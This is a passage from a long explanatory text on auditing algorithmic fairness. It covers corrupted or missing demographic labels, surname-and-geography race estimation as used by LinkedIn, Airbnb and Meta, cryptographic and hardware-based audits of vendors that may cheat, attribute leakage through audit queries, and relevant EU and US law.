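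The resulting model makes at most about 2η more errors than the best fair model. The fairness guarantee depends on λ, a lower limit on the share of the population that is both in a given group and accepted by the best fair model. If the smallest group is 20% of the population and the model accepts half of that group, λ can be 0.1. With that λ and a target ratio of 0.8, corrupting 0.1% of the records can lower the guaranteed ratio to about 0.73, and corrupting 1% lowers it to zero. Celis and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee both accuracy and fairness if λ may be arbitrarily small. For example, an adversary who can change 1% of the group labels can relabel every member of a group that makes up 1% of the data.

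They tested two attacks on COMPAS, each corrupting gender for 3.5% of people. Their method reached fairness ratios of 0.92 and 0.91 with about 60% accuracy, while a model with no fairness constraint had a ratio of 0.80 and 67% accuracy. Lamy and colleagues' method reached at most 0.84 under one attack but 0.97 under the other, with 57% accuracy. A correction designed for random errors may therefore also handle deliberate ones, but a regulator can't rely on it to do so.

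### People who decline to answer

A vendor could also let people choose whether to answer. Mozannar and colleagues adapt their first step by training the learner on everyone and the auditor only on those who answered. For equalized odds, this works if a person's willingness to answer depends only on their group and actual outcome. It can fail if willingness is related to the decision in some other way. Suppose a company hires half of a group's candidates, and 80% of those hired reveal their group but only 40% of those rejected do. The hiring rate among people who answer is then 67%. The hiring protocol of He and colleagues carries this risk because candidates are asked after they know the result.

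He and colleagues acknowledge that people almost never decline to answer at random, and suggest reporting a range that covers the worst cases, which can be wide. Suppose an employer hired 20 of 40 known women, 16 of 40 known men, and 8 of 20 candidates who declined to give their gender. The women's hiring rate could be anywhere from 12 percentage points lower than the men's to 28 points higher.

Missing answers may matter less for choosing a training method than for measuring a gap. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid some or all of the group labels in US census data from five training methods and checked which method an audit would recommend. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random seed and sample changed it in 54%. However, Tomar judged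 the results using the true labels, which a real auditor wouldn't have, and left out groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data.

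## How can a company measure bias by race when it never asked for race?

Many companies have never asked their users about race, and when they do ask, few people answer. A company can estimate race from details it already has. The usual US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and home area to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed it to study inequalities in health care, and others have since applied it to lending, tax audits and advertising.

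### From a surname and an area to a probability

For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′), summed over all groups r′

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. Both figures come from public US Census tables. Here is the calculation for one person, with invented figures:

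| Group | Share of people with the surname | Share of the group living in the ZIP code | Product | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 40% | 6 in 100,000 | 2.4 | 77.4% |
| White | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 16.1% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 2 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 6.5% |

Based on the surname alone, this person is most likely white. Adding the ZIP code greatly raises the probability that the person is Black.

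The formula assumes that within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This is often false. For instance, Americans with Vietnamese surnames and those with Indian surnames tend to live in different places, but the formula uses one set of location figures for all Asian Americans.

To measure a disparity, a company can count each person partly in every group, in proportion to these probabilities. If f is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one, the estimated approval rate for group r is

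Σ P(r) × f / Σ P(r), summed over all applicants

Suppose three applicants have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of being Black, and a lender refuses the first and approves the other two. The estimated approval rate is 0.6 / 1.4, or 43%, for Black applicants and 1.4 / 1.6, or 88%, for everyone else.

### Which way the errors go

This estimate can be badly wrong even if every probability is accurate. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have an 80% probability of being Black and the other half have a 20% probability. The lender approves 34% of the first half and 46% of the second. The formula then gives approval rates of 36.4% for Black applicants and 43.6% for everyone else, a gap of 7.2 percentage points.

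That estimate is correct if the lender treats people with the same surname and ZIP code alike. But the lender would have the same overall figures if it approved 30% of all Black applicants and 50% of everyone else, wherever they lived, which is a true gap of 20 points. In general, the estimate is too low if Black applicants do worse on average than others with the same surname and ZIP code, and too high if they do better.

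Some companies instead assign each person to a single group, such as the one with a probability above 50%. In the example, this produces a gap of 12 points, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

Errors in inferred race can also hide discrimination from outside auditors. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) studied audits in which a researcher targets two advertisements at the same audience and compares who sees each. Using simulated advertisements, they found that uncorrected errors made such audits miss real bias when the bias or the sample was small. They corrected for this by measuring the error rates on people whose race was known and working out how those errors affected the comparison. They also cited a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes overstated and sometimes understated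 disparities, but could still help identify their direction.

### LinkedIn's encrypted measurement

About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains that results for these volunteers don't generalise to other members. For example, 34.6% of white volunteers and 33.4% of Black volunteers held senior jobs, while LinkedIn's estimates for a random sample of US members were 23.3% and 21.9%.

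LinkedIn tried adjusting the volunteers' results for who had chosen to answer. This gave the right direction of bias but an unreliable size. In June 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* described the system LinkedIn uses instead, called PPRE. It is a form of multi-party computation between two of the company's own teams. A testing team handles the race estimates, and a product team holds the results of the AI system under test. A measurement takes six steps:

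1. The testing team applies randomised response to the volunteers' answers, with ε = 4.5. With six groups, this leaves 94.74% of answers unchanged and flips 5.26%.
2. It calculates BISG probabilities, combines them with the randomised answers, and lowers any probability above 0.825 by a small random amount. Without this clipping, an unusually confident entry could reveal that a member had answered the survey.
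3. It encrypts the member IDs and the probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
4. The product team encrypts those IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends its own table of encrypted IDs and encrypted results.
5. The testing team encrypts the product team's IDs a second time. The order of the two encryptions doesn't matter, so each member now has the same code in both tables. The team joins the tables and deletes the codes.
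6. The testing team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to weight the results, which stay encrypted. The product team then decrypts only the figures for whole groups.

The last step uses a type of encryption that lets the testing team add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, but not divide them. The team therefore calculates the top and bottom of each fraction separately and multiplies both by the same random number. For the three applicants above, the top is 0.6 and the bottom is 1.4. If the random number is 7, the product team sees 4.2 and 9.8, which still give 43%.

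The paper concedes that an ε of 4.5 provides little protection by itself, because a randomised answer is usually true. Randomisation can still distort the data on small groups. If 100 of 10,000 volunteers belong to a group, about 95 of them will report it after randomisation, but so will about 104 people from other groups.

### What LinkedIn found

LinkedIn's first production measurement covered a system that ranks members. It compared members of historically marginalised groups (Black, Hispanic and Native American) with everyone else, because comparing all six groups separately would have required enough examples of many more pairings. For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, it checked whether the lower-ranked person had turned out to be more relevant, which would suggest that the system had undervalued that person. None of the top six positions showed a statistically significant bias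 of this kind.

The second test covered a system that recommends items to members, and compared the quality of its recommendations across all six groups. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped, so LinkedIn classed the bias as low. However, every group scored below 80% of the average for the system's full test data, probably because the test left out members outside the US and members in states whose privacy laws restrict such measurements.

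Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that groups are treated equally. If two estimates each have a 95% margin of error of 1 point and differ by 1.8 points, their intervals overlap even though the difference is statistically significant. LinkedIn's intervals also account only for sampling error, not for errors in the race estimates. When a surname and area give little clue to someone's race, that person counts almost equally in every group, which shrinks the measured gap.

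LinkedIn also ran the ranking test on artificial data for 40,000 searches, where it had set the differences between neighbours in advance. The encrypted calculation recovered every difference to within 0.0003. This is good evidence that the encryption doesn't distort the arithmetic, but the test didn't measure how accurately BISG estimates members' race.

LinkedIn checked BISG separately against the volunteers' answers. Adding first names gave no meaningful improvement. Replacing the ZIP code with a first name slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. LinkedIn has not adjusted the Census figures to match its own members, and the volunteers may differ from its other members.

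The system only works in the US. The paper notes that European countries lack shared definitions of ethnicity, a problem encryption can't solve. The system was also expensive to build, because testing the exchange between the two teams cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable software run by one team.

### Two other approaches

Airbnb and Meta also estimate race, but they divide the work differently:

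| | LinkedIn | Airbnb | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for the system | Its own commitment to fair AI | Anti-discrimination work that included a 2016 civil rights audit | A federal housing discrimination case |
| Source of race data | Surname and ZIP code, plus volunteers' answers | Other people's impressions of a first name and photo | Surname and ZIP code |
| Who produces the estimates | An internal team | An outside partner | Meta's own software |
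| Main privacy protection | Encrypted tables | Removing links to accounts and making records alike | Adding noise to group totals |
| Use | Measuring bias | Measuring bias | Measuring bias and changing who sees advertisements |

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures perceived race, meaning the race other people think someone is. This suits Airbnb's problem, because a host who discriminates may be reacting to a guest's name and photo. Users can opt out, and Airbnb says its specialist team receives the perceptions only after names, photos and anything else that could identify an account have been removed.

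Even with names removed, Airbnb could identify a guest with an unusual booking history. If only one guest had 13 acceptances and 2 rejections, for example, Airbnb could find that guest in its own records. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses p-sensitive k-anonymity, which requires that at least k people share each combination of booking figures and that they include at least p different perceived races. If k is 5, p is 2 and exactly five people share the guest's figures, Airbnb can't tell which of the five records belongs to the guest. But if four of the five are perceived as white, Airbnb can still be 80% sure that the guest is perceived as white. Differential privacy would limit how much someone could learn about the guest from the data, even if they had other information.

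In its *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025), Airbnb reports that more booking attempts succeeded for every perceived racial group and that the gaps between groups narrowed. But a company with a good system for measuring bias can still fail to apply it where the bias is. Tech Brew (2021) reported that outside researchers studying Smart Pricing, Airbnb's automatic pricing tool, came across a racial disparity that the company had missed, even though Airbnb said that reducing such disparities was one of the tool's goals.

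### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta built its system to settle a lawsuit. The US government alleged that Meta's advertising system discriminated in choosing who saw housing ads, partly because its algorithms relied on protected characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required it to reduce differences by sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Department.

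Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) uses the sex listed in people's profiles and estimates race with BISG. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Mashayekhi et al., 2023) describes how the system collects the surnames and ZIP codes of people who have seen an advertisement. When a batch is large enough, BISG software turns it into noisy totals by race and the system clears the batch. Meta does not keep reported or estimated race in its user database.

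The system then compares the mix of groups among those views with the mix in the eligible audience. Its measure, which Meta calls variance, is the total variation that Dwork and colleagues use to compare two people's chances. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men receive only 40% of the views, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users. The software that sets these bids receives a numerical summary of each user, but not anyone's estimated race. It can change the racial mix only if those summaries contain redundant encodings of race.

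In October 2023, Meta extended the system from housing to US employment and credit advertisements, according to the company's announcement, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

### What outside evaluations of Meta found

The settlement required an independent reviewer. Meta proposed and paid for the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Department approved it. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed that Meta had met every target between May and August 2024. For example, estimated racial variance had to be at most 10% for 81.0% of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views, and Meta achieved this for 85.5%.

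Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. It tested Meta's methods on artificial data because it had no data on individual users. The results of those tests changed with the probability threshold for assigning someone a race. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% as standard practice.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without relying on Meta's figures. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one in each pair as housing, which switched the system on for it. They built the audiences from North Carolina voter records so that they could infer viewers' race from the regions where Meta reported showing the advertisements.

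Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. The researchers didn't know Meta's baseline, so they used the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. This makes the comparison partly circular, but that average was 42% Black, close to the 43% they estimated from the number of voters Meta had matched to accounts.

Without any label, 60–65% of the views of an advertisement for a hair product went to Black users. The system lowered that share to 43–44% with a housing label, but only to 55–60% with an employment or credit label. Meta had no legal obligation to meet the housing targets for employment or credit advertisements.

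The system made delivery fairer, but on average it also reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.0%. In four of six tests with the hair advertisement, both groups being compared saw less of it. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) criticizes the targets because a company can meet them by "leveling down" the better-served group without helping the other.

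Imana and colleagues found two further gaps in the settlement. First, it counts views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal. Second, it counts every advertisement equally, however many people see it, so Meta could leave the largest 19% of advertisements uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. The researchers had no evidence that Meta was leaving the largest advertisements uncorrected.

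### How much trust do these systems still require?

LinkedIn's design protects members from a careless or curious employee. A leak from one team wouldn't expose a table of names, races and results. But both teams work for LinkedIn, and they could reconstruct that table by pooling their data and keys.

The testing team also has to delete its readable copy in step 3. If it kept the copy, it could often match the probabilities it decrypts in step 6 to particular members, because few people share both a surname and a ZIP code. It would then know who was in the product team's data, though not their results.

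The testing team can't check the product team's results because it never sees them unencrypted, so a product team that wanted to pass could supply false figures. The encryption doesn't prove to outsiders that the measurement is honest. That would require an outside check or a cryptographic proof about the data and calculation.

Protecting the estimates also does little to stop a company that wants to discriminate. BISG uses public tables, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can repeat the calculation. Imana and colleagues therefore question what Meta's added noise protects. Meta hasn't told even the reviewer how much noise it adds, and it could blame that noise if an outside test disagreed with its figures. Noise has a clearer purpose at LinkedIn, where it protects answers members gave voluntarily.

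### Should companies estimate race without asking?

The main argument for estimating race is that the alternative is often no measurement. A survey that 6% of people answer can't show how a system treats the rest, and a company that avoids the subject can discriminate without knowing it. Estimation covers nearly everyone in the US, needs no new data from them, and can produce group averages without storing a label for anyone. It can also find large disparities despite its errors, as long as the sample is big enough.

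People who chose not to reveal their race may not want a company to guess it. An opt-out like Airbnb's helps only those who know about the programme. LinkedIn's paper acknowledges that a dataset built to measure fairness could later be used to discriminate, which would most harm the people it was meant to protect. The six categories in LinkedIn's system also include no separate group for people of Middle Eastern descent, so the system can't detect bias against them. The US government added such a category in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it.

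The privacy objection is weaker when a company uses its estimates of race only for group averages and then deletes them, since it already has the names and addresses. Accuracy is the more serious problem if the company isn't trusted. Poor estimates often make a disparity look smaller, so a company that wants to appear fair has little reason to improve them. A large measured gap is a good reason to investigate, but a small one shouldn't be enough to clear the company unless someone has checked the estimates against the race people report for themselves.

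## How can an outsider check a vendor that may cheat?

Meta's reviewer, Guidehouse, could confirm the company's arithmetic but not its data. An audit of a vendor that may cheat has to establish more than this:

- The vendor uses the tested model for its real decisions.
- The test data resemble the people the vendor decides on.
- The fairness result is correct.
- The audit exposes neither the model nor anyone's protected attribute.

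An auditor could check most of this directly by reading the model, the data and the decisions, but vendors treat their models as trade secrets and the records are private. An auditor who only sends in test applications can't tell whether the vendor uses the same model for real customers. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic tools for this problem.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

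Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by multiplying their income by one secret weight and their years in work by another, then adding the results. It approves anyone who scores at least 20. Before the audit, the bank commits to its weights, which means that outsiders can't read them and the bank can't change them. The bank can do this, for example, by publishing a hash of the weights together with a long random number. If the hash covered only the weights, outsiders could hash likely weights until they found a match.

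A zero-knowledge proof then lets the bank convince an auditor that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of someone who proves that their income is below $30,000 without disclosing it. Similarly, the bank could prove that its weights give a certain applicant a score of at least 20.

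A small calculation shows how someone can check a result without seeing the numbers behind it. Let numbers wrap round at 101, and let the secret weights be 3 and 5. For each weight w, the auditor holds a random key K and the bank holds a tag:

tag = K + Δ × w

Δ is another random number, which only the auditor knows. The parties get these numbers from a preliminary protocol, without learning each other's secrets. If Δ is 20 and the keys are 11 and 40, the bank's tags are 71 and 39.

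An applicant with an income of 4 (in tens of thousands) and 2 years in work scores 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22. The bank combines its tags in the same way and gets 4 × 71 + 2 × 39 = 362, which wraps round to 59. The auditor combines its keys and gets 4 × 11 + 2 × 40 = 124, which wraps round to 23. For a score of 22, the tag should be 23 + 20 × 22 = 463, which also wraps round to 59, so the auditor accepts. To claim a score of 30, the bank would need the tag 17, which it can't work out without Δ. A guess would be right about 1% of the time here, but much less often in real systems, which use much larger numbers.

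In this example the auditor sees the score, which reveals something about the weights. A full proof hides the score too and shows only that it is at least 20. This takes many more steps because the bank has to express the comparison as additions and multiplications. Those extra steps are one reason such proofs are so much slower than ordinary computing.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) uses tags of this kind, which convince only the auditor who holds the keys. Other proofs replace the auditor's random choices with the output of a hash function, so anyone can check the proofs later. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* presents a publicly checkable proof of fairness.

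### Proving fair training

*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi et al., 2023) certifies how a company trained its model instead of testing the finished model, partly because test results can depend heavily on the test sample. It introduces fair training procedures for decision trees, and the company proves that it followed one of them. On four common datasets, the proof took less than two minutes for either statistical parity or equalized odds.

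The certificate relies on the vendor's own training data, which may not be representative of its customers. It also doesn't show which model the vendor uses afterwards. As Franzese and colleagues point out, each customer would need a further proof that the decision about them came from the certified tree.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a vendor correctly trained a model on the data it committed to, using XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The proof does not show that the model is fair.

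### A certificate for each customer

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a certificate of individual fairness. The certificate is a distance, ε, such that anyone of any race or sex whose other data are within ε of the customer's should get the same decision. To find ε, the system sets the protected attribute to each possible value in turn and measures the customer's distance to the nearest point where the decision changes. It reports the smallest of these distances, or a slightly lower figure that is easier to prove.

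The system also has to compare the customer's own decision under each value of the sensitive attribute, a step missing from the paper's main algorithm. Without this check, a bank could approve every man and refuse every woman and still get a certificate that looks perfect. The decision would never change among men or among women, so both distances would be unlimited. The distance also counts a different postcode as a real difference between people, so a bank that redlines could still issue good certificates.

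Each certificate took about 1.17 minutes to produce on German credit data, and the customer can check one in seconds. But the neural networks tested had at most ten hidden neurons, and Yadav and colleagues say the method may not be practical for very large models.

### Checking the decisions customers received

OATH measures group fairness among the real customers of a vendor, such as a bank. Each customer signs their application and the bank signs its answer, so neither can later deny what they sent. The customer also sends the auditor a hash of both. This exchange takes about a quarter of a second. At the audit, the bank proves that the gap in approval rates between groups, across all its records, is below a set limit. The auditor then picks an equal number of records at random from each group. For each one, the bank proves that the record matches the customer's hash and that the model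 it committed to produced the answer. Unlike the check in *Blind Justice*, this audit doesn't depend on a customer asking for it.

A sample is enough because a bank can't hide much unfairness by falsifying only a few records. To make the gap look smaller by ε, it has to falsify at least a share ε/2 of one group's records. If the auditor checks ν records from each group,

chance of escaping detection ≤ (1 − ε/2)^ν

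If an auditor checks 3,800 records from each group, a bank that hides one percentage point of the gap has about a 5 in a billion chance of going undetected. If it hides a quarter of a point, the chance is 0.9%. The auditor needs no more checks for a million customers than for 100,000. An audit of this size took about 83 minutes for a logistic regression.

OATH doesn't help people who want to keep their protected attribute from the vendor. Customers include it in their applications, and the vendor uses it to apply a different threshold to each group, as in the correction method of Hardt and colleagues. The auditor learns only how many customers are in each group. Franzese and colleagues assume that customers tell the truth, that nobody invents customers, and that the parties don't collude.

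### A limit calculated from the model itself

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid running the model on anyone's data. They use its parameters and two facts about each feature: δ, the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δ, the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average. For a logistic regression with weights w, they prove that

gap in average predictions ≤ ¼ × |Σ w × δ| + ½ × Σ |w| × Δ

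where both sums run over all features. For neural networks they calculate a similar limit layer by layer. On a laptop, they produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They put the time OATH would need for a network with 42.5 million parameters at 115 days.

The method is fast, but its limit is too loose to show that a model is fair. Suppose a model has one feature with a weight of 1, the groups' averages differ by 0.2, and nobody is more than 2 away from their group's average. The limit is then 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, although no gap can exceed 1. In the tests where Zhang and colleagues compared their limits with actual gaps, every limit was above 1, and the highest was about 2,022.

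They therefore use the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design, but this can mislead too. Of two networks trained on the Adult data, one had an actual parity gap of 9.5 percentage points and a score of 57.0, while the other had a gap of only 0.7 points but a score of 54.8. A vendor can also lower a logistic regression's score by shrinking all its weights, which also works against the constraint in *Blind Justice*. The 343-second result shows that these proofs can handle large models, but it doesn't show that a large model was fair.

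| System | What the vendor proves | Reported cost | Where the attributes come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential-PROFITT | It trained a decision tree with a fair procedure | Under 2 minutes | The vendor's training data |
| FairProof | People similar to this customer get the same decision | About 1.17 minutes per customer, for a tiny network | No group labels needed, since it tries every value |
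| OATH | The approval gap among real customers is below a limit | 0.25 seconds per customer and 83 minutes per audit, for a logistic regression | Customers, who give them to the vendor |
| FairZK | A score that limits the gap, calculated from the parameters | 343 seconds for 47 million parameters | Public statistics or a separate dataset |

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program, and outsiders can check that statement. For an audit, the vendor could load its encrypted model, and whoever holds the protected attributes could load those. The program would release only the fairness result. Because the chip runs ordinary code, this is usually much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. The vendor could also make its real decisions inside the protected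 area, which would help show that the model in use is the one that was tested.

In return, everyone has to trust the chip's design and manufacturer. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the keys that Intel chips used to sign these statements. Anyone with such a key could forge a statement. A vendor that hosts the audit on its own computers also has physical access to the chips, and it can still load false data into an honest program.

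### What audit answers reveal

A correct audit can still reveal people's attributes through its results. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, consider a company whose developers can't see race or sex but may ask a compliance team how fair a model is. Suppose the test data contain 20 members of a protected group and 80 other people, and the developers want to know whether a certain woman is a member. They ask about two models that differ only in their decision on her:

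| Model | Members approved | Others approved | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model, which refuses her | 8 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 10 points |
| Second model, if she is a member | 9 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 5 points |
| Second model, if she is not a member | 8 of 20 | 41 of 80 | 11.25 points |

Subtracting the first answer from the second gives −5 or +1.25, which tells the developers her group. The request looks harmless because the two models are almost equally accurate. Even if the compliance team reports only whether the gap is below 7 points, the developers can learn her group, because the second model passes only if she is a member. The developers can repeat this for each person to find out everyone's group. Hamman and colleagues show that if one group is small, the developers need far fewer questions than there are people.

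A minimum group size doesn't block this subtraction, just as it didn't on the hiring dashboard of He and colleagues. But larger groups make each person's effect smaller. In a group of 2,000, one decision changes the approval rate by 0.05 percentage points, which rounding to whole points would usually hide. The developers could still get around the rounding with enough questions, so the compliance team also has to limit how many it answers.

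Differential privacy gives a firmer limit. Hamman and colleagues add random noise to the answers, in an amount that depends on the group sizes and the number of questions. By their formula, with two questions and ε = 1, the noise is typically about 0.75 percentage points for groups of 2,000 and 8,000, but over 130 points for groups of 20 and 80, which makes the answers useless. In their test on 100 people from the Adult data, the noise stopped an attacker from reconstructing the groups, but they had set ε to 100, which is far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

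### Commit first, then test on fresh data

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct, but not that the vendor used suitable data. Most research has concentrated on proving individual decisions, and Scaramuzza and colleagues found much less work on data preparation and training. In July 2026, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, reported that a certificate based on data the vendor already knew need not hold once the model is in use. Their remedy is to carry out the audit in a fixed order:

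1. The vendor commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample from the population the model is meant for.
3. The vendor proves that the committed model meets the standard on that sample.

The vendor has to commit to its model before the auditor draws the sample, so it can't fit the model to the sample. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes is very likely to come close to the standard in the whole population. The procedure works with any secure commitment and proof system, so auditors can add it to some existing schemes.

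The sample has to be large. Suppose the standard is an error rate of at most 10%, and the auditor accepts up to 12% in a sample of 10,000 people. A model that meets the standard then has less than a 0.1% chance of failing, and a model with a true error rate above 14% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Halving these two-point margins takes a sample of 40,000 people.

Fairness is harder to measure because chance affects both groups' rates. By the same formula, a sample of 10,000 people from each group gives a margin of error about twice as wide. If the standard allowed a gap of at most 5 percentage points, passing would guarantee only that the true gap is below about 13 points. The formula is cautious, so the measured gap would usually be much closer to the true gap.

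A fresh sample must also come from the right population. A random sample of a city's adults may be quite different from a bank's applicants, and the auditor may have to rely on the bank to find out who applies.

The vendor sees the sample during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse it. Luck and colleagues suggest gathering new data for each audit, hiding the data from the vendor with multi-party computation, or continuously auditing decisions on real users. Gathering new data is expensive if every audit needs thousands of people whose group the auditor knows. Multi-party computation lets the auditor reuse a sample, but the vendor could still learn about it from repeated results, as in the subtraction example.

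Checks must also continue after deployment, because the vendor could switch models and its customers could change. Each decision can come with its own proof, as in FairProof, or with a hash that lets the auditor check it later, as in OATH. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a newer version of the OATH paper, uses the term "online fairness certificates" for results based on the data a vendor receives while its model is in use.

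Such certificates cover only decisions the vendor has already made, so the auditor has to keep renewing them. They also leave out people who never applied. For example, a lender that advertises only in white neighbourhoods could approve Black and white applicants at the same rate, and its application records wouldn't show who never saw the advertisements.

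## Who may collect protected attributes, and will people hand them over?

Almost every way of checking a vendor requires knowing which protected group some people belong to, but a company can't always ask them. EU privacy law restricts what a company may do with many protected attributes, and US credit law restricts asking about them.

### The EU's exception for detecting bias

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, covers race and ethnicity, politics, religion and similar beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometrics used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on it, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to them. InfoJobs used only age and gender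 in its large test of the hiring protocol, so the stricter rules for special categories did not apply.

One exception is explicit consent, but candidates can hardly give it freely to an employer that is judging them. He and colleagues expect consent to be more likely to be valid if an independent third party collects the answers without the employer's involvement and uses them only to monitor fairness.

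The GDPR also allows processing that serves a substantial public interest and has a basis in law. The EU's AI Act provides such a basis for detecting and correcting bias. The original exception covered only providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put a wider version into a new Article 4a. It sets six conditions:

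1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits restrict re-use, and the company applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the company documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
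6. The company's records explain why it strictly needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a now also covers deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) and AI systems that aren't high-risk. In these added cases, the bias must be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article permits checks for such bias but doesn't require them. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for the wider exception to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, and the final text requires strict necessity.

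The permission in Article 4a is already in force, but the Act's requirement to examine high-risk systems for bias does not start until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

The change also matters for systems already in use. He and colleagues designed their protocol when the exception covered only the data for training, validating and testing a system. The new wording for deployers has no such limit and mentions outputs that influence later inputs, so an employer can probably use Article 4a to test a hiring system it is running. The permission for providers of high-risk systems still refers to the rules on training and test data, so the firm that sells the system may have less freedom to check it after release than the employer that buys it.

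These conditions protect people better against a careless vendor than a dishonest one. Article 4a lets the vendor hold the attributes, and on a plain reading, its ban on access by others stops the vendor from sharing them with an independent auditor. The deletion rule also makes continuous monitoring harder, because a company that has corrected one bias must collect the data again to look for the next.

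### When a US lender may ask

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars US lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. But a lender must ask about ethnicity, race and sex when the loan is to buy or refinance the applicant's main home. The applicant may decline to answer, but if they applied in person, the lender must then note these details as best it can from their appearance or surname.

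A lender may also ask as part of a self-test, a voluntary study of whether it complies with the Act, if it tells applicants that they needn't answer. If the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, the results are privileged, so regulators and applicants generally can't obtain them for a discrimination case. The privilege covers only tests that produce new information, so it doesn't protect a lender that estimates race from the names and addresses in its existing loan files.

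Federal policy has turned against disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking rule can be illegal if it harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B. The doctrine remains in employment law because Congress wrote it into statute in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But a lender that no longer expects disparate impact claims has less reason to pay for a self-test.

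A company may have a reason not to look for discrimination. Andrus and Villeneuve point out in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that a company exposes itself to legal liability if it finds discrimination and has no plan to fix it.

### Does a disguised or estimated attribute count?

US and EU law approach this differently, because Regulation B restricts asking and the GDPR restricts processing.

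A lender whose web page asks for someone's race has probably made a forbidden inquiry, even if the browser encrypts or randomises the answer before sending it. Andrus and Villeneuve observe that in many domains the law prohibits only asking explicitly, which pushes companies to estimate protected attributes instead, even though estimates carry some of the greatest risks to accuracy and privacy.

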